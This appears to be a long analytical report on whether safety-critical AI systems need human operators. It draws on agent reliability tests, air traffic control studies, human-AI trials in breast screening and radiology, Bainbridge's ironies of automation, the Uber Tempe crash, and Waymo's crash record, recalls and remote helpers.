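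People fail long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that testers should compare models with human success rates on the same tasks rather than with a fixed success rate. On that comparison, it suggests that models will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR has given its data on human failures little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The human comparison is reasonable for a job like driving, where human drivers' record is already the benchmark. It would not help with a system that has to meet a fixed numerical target, as flight-critical equipment does.

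### Handing over the doubtful cases

An agent does not need to get every case right if it can recognise the ones it is likely to get wrong. In selective prediction, a system acts on the cases it is confident about and hands the others to a person. This works only if its confidence tends to be lower on the cases it would get wrong.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and misreads 100. It sends a doctor the 200 scans it is least confident about and decides the other 800 itself.

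| Program's doubt | Errors among the 200 it hands over | Errors among the 800 it decides | Error rate on the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks its errors well | 80 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Has nothing to do with its errors | 20 | 80 | 10% |

If the program's confidence scores don't help identify its errors, the doctor reads 200 scans and the program's error rate on the rest stays the same. This can happen even when the program is well calibrated. A program that is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence for every scan is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which scans a doctor should see.

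Even if the program's doubt is informative, it would have to hand over more than 99.9 percent of the scans it would misread to get its error rate on the 800 scans down to 1 in 10,000. The doctor would also have to read the difficult scans correctly.

Most of the Princeton group's agents could modestly raise their accuracy on GAIA by skipping the questions they doubted. On the airline tasks, most did no better than if they had skipped at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability to choose which tasks to skip. This weakness matters more to the case for an operator than inconsistency does, because a safe fallback often depends on the system detecting that something is wrong.

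The group asked the agent to rate its confidence after it had finished each task, when it might already have issued the refund. That is soon enough for reading a scan, because a doctor can review the result before anyone acts on it, but an anaesthesia system has to flag a doubtful dose before giving it. The group used self-ratings because ordinary users of commercial models have no other practical method. A company that can inspect a model's internal calculations, or train a separate program to predict the model's failures, might do better.

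### Simulated air traffic control

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on part of a safety-critical job, the controller's side of realistic radio exchanges. The best set-up scored 0.31 on ROUGE-L, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a model's wording matches a human controller's. The paper describes this as far below the reliability that safety-critical use requires. But the score can't be read as a failure rate, because a safe instruction in unusual words scores low, while a copy of the controller's sentence with one wrong digit in the altitude scores high.

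The study has stronger evidence that errors compound. All nine models recovered when the researchers gave them the true record of the conversation so far, which suggests that much of the trouble came from errors that had built up during the exchange. A sample transcript made eight of the nine sound more like controllers, but an automated judge did not rate their messages any higher. The largest openly available model did worst of all. The researchers recommend keeping current language models out of the control loop and using them to help people do more, by drafting routine transmissions, supporting training or screening recordings.

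*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) examined whether models understand controllers' instructions. It found that ordinary average scores substantially overestimate reliability, because errors cluster in the details where mistakes are most dangerous. Models often identified the type of action correctly but got the runway or a limit on movement wrong. In a hypothetical case, a model that turns "hold short of runway 27 left" into "hold short of runway 27 right" gets most of the words right but may let an aircraft roll onto an active runway. Performance fell by roughly a factor of ten when the models had to rely on speech recognition under realistic voice conditions.

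Both studies tested language models, and a system built to control traffic might do much better or fail differently. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator for training and testing such systems. The simulator counts losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, and checks whether the system follows procedure. It can also run faster than real time, so researchers can collect far more hours of evidence than with live traffic. A count of lost separations per simulated hour would be much closer to what a regulator needs than a comparison of wording.

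### The distance from regulators' targets

The most accurate agent in the Princeton tests failed one run in five. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, a safety function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, or 2,000 times less often. The comparison is crude, because a wrong answer to a web question harms nobody and shutting down a machine is much simpler than an agent's task. But the agents also fell short on following rules, and even the most accurate one broke a rule in about one task in 100.

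The tests are also too small to show that an agent is highly reliable. Five runs of each of GAIA's 165 questions make 825 runs, so a perfect score would show with 95 percent confidence only that an agent fails less than about once in 275 runs. The real bound would be weaker, because five attempts at one question reveal less about a job than attempts at five different questions. Five runs of a task also cannot distinguish a very good agent from an adequate one, because an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time will pass all five runs in 95 percent of cases and get a perfect consistency score.

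Rabanser and colleagues do not present their scores as failure rates. In conventional engineering, a failure rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. They argue that none of these yet exists for general agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. All three are easier to establish for a system that does one job in a restricted operating domain, such as controlling traffic in a single sector of airspace. Such systems are therefore likely to be the first with failure rates that a regulator could use.

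## Trials of people working with AI

Current AI agents' unreliability justifies keeping a human operator only if the operator catches their errors in time and doesn't overrule them too often when they are right. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, mainly in medicine, and the results depend a great deal on what work the person still does.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI can let one operator do more work comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's national screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The trial compared this double reading with reading supported by a program called Transpara.

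Transpara scored the cancer risk of each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to read the images before switching on the program's marks for possible cancer. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that looked clear and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

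| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists with AI found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 for those without it, and raised hardly any more false alarms. The trial also met its goal of showing that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

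The radiologists often dismissed the program's suspicions. Transpara gave its top score to 3,800 examinations, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in the whole AI group. Hernström and colleagues report that even among the 655 examinations that the program rated most suspicious, radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent, although they were told to recall all of these women except for obvious false alarms. The researchers credit these decisions with keeping false alarms low, though some of the dismissals may have been mistakes. Radiologists were also the fallback when the program failed to run, and read those 342 examinations in the usual way.

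MASAI did not test the program alone or a single radiologist without it. The trial therefore shows that one radiologist with AI can usually do the work of two, but not how many of the program's errors the radiologist corrected. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, comes closer to separating the AI's contribution from the radiologist's. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI with no radiologist reading the image found 2 percent fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The radiologist evidently helped the AI find more cancers, but the difference was small.

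Results from ordinary practice are consistent with those of MASAI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it. In Denmark's national programme, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while the reading workload fell by a third. These were not randomised trials, so differences between the groups of women or radiologists may explain part of the gains.

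### Combinations compared with the better partner

MASAI compared people who had AI with people who didn't. For someone deciding whether to keep an operator, it is more useful to compare people who have AI with the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

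The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but scored 0.23 below the better of the two partners working alone.

The average hides an important split. When people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

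| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, had little basis for judging when the AI was wrong.

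A short calculation shows why a better AI can make the person less useful. Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and that the operator corrects a share c of its errors but changes a share w of its right answers into wrong ones. The error rate of the combination is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Take an operator who corrects half the errors and spoils 2 percent of the right answers. (These numbers are invented.)

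| AI's error rate alone | Error rate with the operator |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |

The same operator improves a mediocre system and makes an excellent one 20 times worse. To help the system in the last row, she would have to change fewer than 1 in 2,000 right answers to wrong ones while catching half of the errors. But the formula counts all errors equally. A hospital might reasonably accept some extra false alarms if its radiologists caught cancers that the AI would have missed.

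These experiments are only a rough guide to safety-critical work. Many used students or online workers, and some involved tasks where mistakes injure nobody, such as judging hotel reviews. The negative result may also depend on when the studies were done. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The gap appeared again in newer studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Combinations did better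 when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers say this doesn't prove that dividing the work was the cause.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a trial of medical reasoning in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Doctors scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, but the model alone scored 92 percent. This was a single trial, and the symptoms in the written cases had already been selected, whereas doctors seeing real patients have to identify them themselves.

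One argument for keeping a human operator is that people's ability to abstract should give them an advantage in unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this in 2021, on three difficult tasks with examples unlike the AI's training data. *Confirmation bias* reports that people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. One experiment can't settle the question, and a strange example in a data set is much less extreme than an emergency. But the result suggests that people need more than a general ability to abstract to correct an AI on a task that is also hard for them.

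### How radiologists use a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well 227 professional radiologists combined their own judgement with an AI's. One might expect radiologists to do this better than online workers because they are experts. The AI was CheXpert, the chest-image program that cannot take in a patient's history.

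The radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. For some patients, they also saw the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved closer to the AI's. Confident predictions that a disease was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. Clinical histories did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI did not.

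Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent of their own even though both had examined the same X-ray. The researchers described the radiologists' behaviour with an equation:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × own log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. For someone who combined the evidence perfectly, b and d would both equal 1, and she would count the AI's evidence only where it added to her own reading. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and they treated all of the AI's evidence as new.

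Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts a patient's chance of having the disease at 30 percent. The AI also gives 30 percent, based only on the same shadow. This adds no new information, so she should stay at 30 percent. If she treated the AI's estimate as fully independent, she would go up to 62 percent. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would go up to only about 40 percent, because her tendency to discount the AI limits the error from counting the shadow twice.

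The researchers then calculated how best to divide the cases. Because the radiologists combined the evidence so poorly, the best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. For one common finding, when missing a disease would be very harmful, radiologists took part in 51 percent of cases. This arrangement would have reduced harmful errors and taken less of the radiologists' time, but that is a calculation from experimental data, and no hospital has tested the arrangement on live patients.

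The contrast with MASAI probably has several causes. MASAI's program was built for a single disease, and it directed radiologists' attention to particular examinations and then to particular spots. A score that flags an examination for closer reading may be easier to use well than a probability that a radiologist has to combine with her own estimate. Radiologists in MASAI also had to read the images before they saw the program's marks, although they already knew the overall score.

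Radiologists can also trust a program too much. Sánchez describes smaller experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or when the AI missed a cancer. In another trial, a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. So the operator is least reliable as a check when the AI is wrong, which is when the check is needed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

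The people in these experiments had cases to decide, but operators of highly automated systems may have nothing to do for hours. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft.

She argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

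Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Experiments on attention had shown that even motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. The operator may also be unable to check the machine's decisions, because it makes them faster or weighs more information than she can. Companies install the machine because it does the job better than she does, then ask her to judge whether it is working properly.

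Operators who have only been watching a process find it difficult to take over. Their physical skills fade, and so does their knowledge of how the process behaves, which people learn mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens. They also need time to work out what state the process is in. Yet they take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. The crew of Flight 447 faced this problem.

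Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant could draw on skills from years of manual control, but their successors would never acquire those skills. The most dependable systems might require the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely get practice on the job.

Her suggested remedies included regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. These work well for known failures such as an engine fire. But nobody can design a simulator exercise for a fault they haven't thought of, so operators get the least practice at handling novel situations. Sceptics of AI consider the ability to handle such situations the main reason to keep human operators.

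### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Researchers can use colonoscopy to measure how doctors' skills change. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen raises the adenoma detection rate while it is on. Sánchez reports that the rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one randomised trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in another of 1,058. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

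Another study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it routinely. The share of these colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. A fall of this size would matter to patients, because doctors would find no adenoma in more than a fifth of those in whom they would previously have found one.

The study fits Bainbridge's argument, but it is a before-and-after comparison. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs further testing, and says the existing evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

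Even if the loss is real, AI could still help patients overall. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, the smaller of the two trial gains, and habitual use lowers the rate by 6 points when the AI is off. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the AI was on in more than 40 percent of procedures. But that average does not measure how well the operator would serve as a backup. A pilot who flies slightly better with an autopilot and much worse without one may have a better overall record and still be a poor safeguard when the autopilot fails.

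### The safety driver in Tempe

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The crash, described in a 2019 NTSB report, shows how quickly an operator monitoring a self-driving car may have to act.

The car's sensors detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. This is close to the failure that sceptics describe, because a person pushing a bicycle did not fit neatly into any of the program's categories.

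With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that its many false alarms would not make the car brake sharply for no reason. Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver, who had been looking at a television programme on her phone, took hold of the wheel almost at the moment of the collision and braked after it.

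The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to relax when automation usually works. Uber had removed the second employee from each car a few months earlier, and it rarely reviewed recordings from the driver-facing camera.

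A person could therefore have prevented this death, but Uber had arranged the job so that safety depended on her watching a car that usually needed no help. The company had also given up a simpler safeguard by switching off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

One crash can't show how often safety drivers fail. Attentive drivers have presumably prevented many collisions that nobody investigated, and a test car that makes frequent mistakes gives its driver a reason to keep watching. Bainbridge's argument implies that the driver becomes a less reliable safeguard as the software improves, because the driver has less to do.

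### Deciding, reviewing and watching

The evidence differs so much between these cases largely because the people in them had different jobs to do.

| What the person does | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decides every case with AI's help | MASAI, colonoscopy | Large gains in randomised trials, but little or no gain where the AI is the better judge |
| Reviews the cases that the AI flags | ScreenTrustCAD's consensus meetings | Promising, but it depends on the AI flagging the right cases |
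| Watches, and takes over if necessary | Uber's test car | Weak support: attention and skill both tend to fade |

The case for letting a person decide with AI's help is strong when the person is good at the task and has time to think. It is stronger still if they know something the AI does not, such as the patient's history. The AI then adds to the person's own ability. Cummings recommended this arrangement, and evidence from breast screening supports her recommendation.

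A person who is slower than the machine, or less accurate on routine work, is more useful reviewing flagged cases. In one version of ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. Keeping the opinions separate until the meeting also reduces the risk that a radiologist will count the same shadow as evidence twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's score. The remote workers who advise stationary driverless cars have a similar role, since they act only when the car sends a request.

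In such a design, the radiologist sees only flagged scans and so can't correct the AI when it wrongly passes a scan as normal. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination, which protected patients against this kind of error but limited how much work the AI could save.

An operator who only watches is the weakest of the three safeguards, particularly if she has just a second or two to respond. She may still be worth having while a system is new and makes frequent mistakes, or where she would have several minutes to act. But a regulator should not assume that her presence will prevent 90 percent of the harm. Her employer could measure how many errors she catches, for instance by inserting known faults into simulator sessions without telling her when to expect them. If she catches few, spending the money for her job on a better fallback might prevent more harm.

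## The road record of driverless cars

Uber's test car in Tempe had a safety driver who was not watching the road. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, in the largest field test so far of the claim that safety-critical work needs a human operator.

### Observed and expected crashes

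Waymo compares its cars with human drivers who cover the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. In the second category, it gives the reduction as 94.82 percent, or 55 crashes, so human drivers would have had 58 (55/0.9482) and Waymo had 3.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
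|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Chance is unlikely to explain a count as low as 3. That count is statistically compatible with a true average of up to about 9, which would still be about 85 percent below 58.

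Nearly half of the drop in injury crashes came from collisions at junctions, where people run red lights and misjudge turns. Rear-end crashes fell much less and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from handling ordinary driving tasks without lapses of attention. Cummings placed this kind of work on the lower rungs of her ladder and thought it suitable for automation.

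### How Waymo chose the human benchmark

Waymo takes its figures for human drivers from police crash reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved.

Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it raises the human injury figure to account for them. Without that correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries. It classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report, so a few late reports could double its count of three. Even then, the count would be far below the human figure.

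The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, in cars of every age. Waymo says there are no public data suitable for a comparison with taxi drivers, and data on sober drivers' mileage are hard to obtain. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than human drivers in recent car models.

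Empty seats probably explain only a small part of Waymo's lower injury rate. A driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no more safely. But a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags fired also fell, by 82 percent.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies have to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, and until 2025 the reports included scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police. The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and anything that was not a crash on a public road with the software driving. They then read descriptions of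 the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver by then, and human drivers would have had about 203 such crashes over that distance.

| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
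|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The result for Austin is based on two crashes and means very little. Among the cities that IIHS studied, Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent, in San Francisco. Much of the disagreement there comes from the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo assumes that they have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. IIHS found 1.27, using the whole urban area and not adjusting for district or for unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark can greatly change the size of Waymo's advantage but does not reverse it, since Waymo's own reported rate of 0.67 would still be 47 percent lower than the IIHS figure.

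The researchers judged that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle in only two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Crashes with cyclists were slightly more common than for human drivers, but there were only three. Waymo's later and larger count shows a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists.

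Teoh and colleagues warned that driverless cars are not necessarily safe just because they have a lower crash rate than people, since the human average includes bad drivers. They also criticised the federal data. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors, and even the IIHS study depends on Waymo's figure. Companies black out parts of their crash descriptions, and sometimes entire descriptions. Reading the descriptions by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. In the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that the present system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

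Neither comparison settles whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury count rather than listing them separately, because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. IIHS found that human drivers in the four cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, luck would be unlikely to explain the difference. If all three were fatal, the result would be weaker evidence, since a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time.

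### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions across the city with their hazard lights flashing. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted the head of Waymo that one of her cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m.

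GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a later Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymos stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and that people had to remove about 60 of them by hand. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and it said that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote helper to confirm before they go ahead. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo said that a "concentrated spike" in these requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion. The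 software could usually handle one dark junction, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars reaching dark junctions at the same time.

Smaller versions of this have happened since. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that cars got stuck near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. In November, several stalled in floodwater on a San Francisco street, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). GSMinfo reports that the mayor's office now thinks robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and that it uses virtual fences to keep them away from large events.

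These stoppages do not count as crashes unless something hits the car, and nobody has a full tally of them. A California State Assembly document quotes an earlier warning that reported stops are probably a fraction of the total, partly because many people would not think to call the emergency number about a stationary car.

### School buses

A stopped school bus with flashing red lights is even less novel than a dark traffic light. Every US state requires drivers to stop for one, because children may be crossing. By December 2025, the Austin school district had recorded 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, and Atlanta's schools knew of six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off, and the company refused.

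The cars generally recognised that they had to stop for school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that let them move off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop sign. Waymo installed new software by 17 November 2025, but according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations happened after the company had declared the repair complete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

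On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin drove past a stopped school bus after a remote helper answered its question wrongly. The car had stopped for the bus and sent the helper, who was in Michigan, the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings, adds that six vehicles including the Waymo passed the bus during that stop. No one was hurt. The software had detected its uncertainty and used its fallback as intended, but the helper's judgement made things worse.

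### Floods and freeway roadworks

Two recalls in 2026 concerned situations that vary more from case to case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. Waymo had no permanent repair at first, so by 20 April it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). These changes narrowed the operating domain, but in May the company still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas when cars entered flooded streets.

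Roadworks have proved harder to deal with. Waymo began running driverless taxis on California's freeways in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and that seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that he saw signs and lights, and police in the distance, and then the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

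Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) dates the new software to 16 June and the return to freeways to 25 June.

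On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

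These failures do not appear in Waymo's safety comparison, which leaves out freeways. The company says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as injury crashes anyway. But a car travelling at speed through a closed lane endangers people who have no reason to expect it. Because the cars share software, such errors can also occur in clusters, as they did on 18 May.

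This is the best evidence from the road for Cummings's view that engineers fix one failure after another. Waymo patched its software after the May incidents, but its cars were entering construction zones again within five months. A person who sees cones, flashing lights and workers usually concludes that the lane is closed, even if the layout is odd. But the record does not show how common such errors are. Without Waymo's freeway mileage and a matching figure for human drivers, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars or human drivers enter closed lanes more often.

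Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes a June 2026 CNN analysis of hundreds of cases in which robotaxis allegedly made similar mistakes, including running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic and entering crime scenes. Waymo called these largely isolated incidents. Hundreds of cases would be few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, but the count includes only those that people happened to notice and report.

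### What remote helpers do

When a Waymo car meets something confusing, it can send a question to a remote helper, such as whether a road is closed, and the helper replies with advice. Waymo wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the helpers work in the Philippines. The rest are in Arizona and Michigan and include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

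Waymo's helpers do not steer or brake. According to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, Waymo told the US Senate that the helpers do not watch live video while waiting for requests, and that a car can reject their advice. Only the US response team could make a stopped car move, at 2 miles an hour. TechYes (2026) reports that Tesla's staff occasionally drive its robotaxis remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

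A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how a driverless car and its helpers divide the work. A child ran into the road from between two cars near a school, and a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. No helper was watching at the time, so none could have prevented the collision. Afterwards, a helper called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

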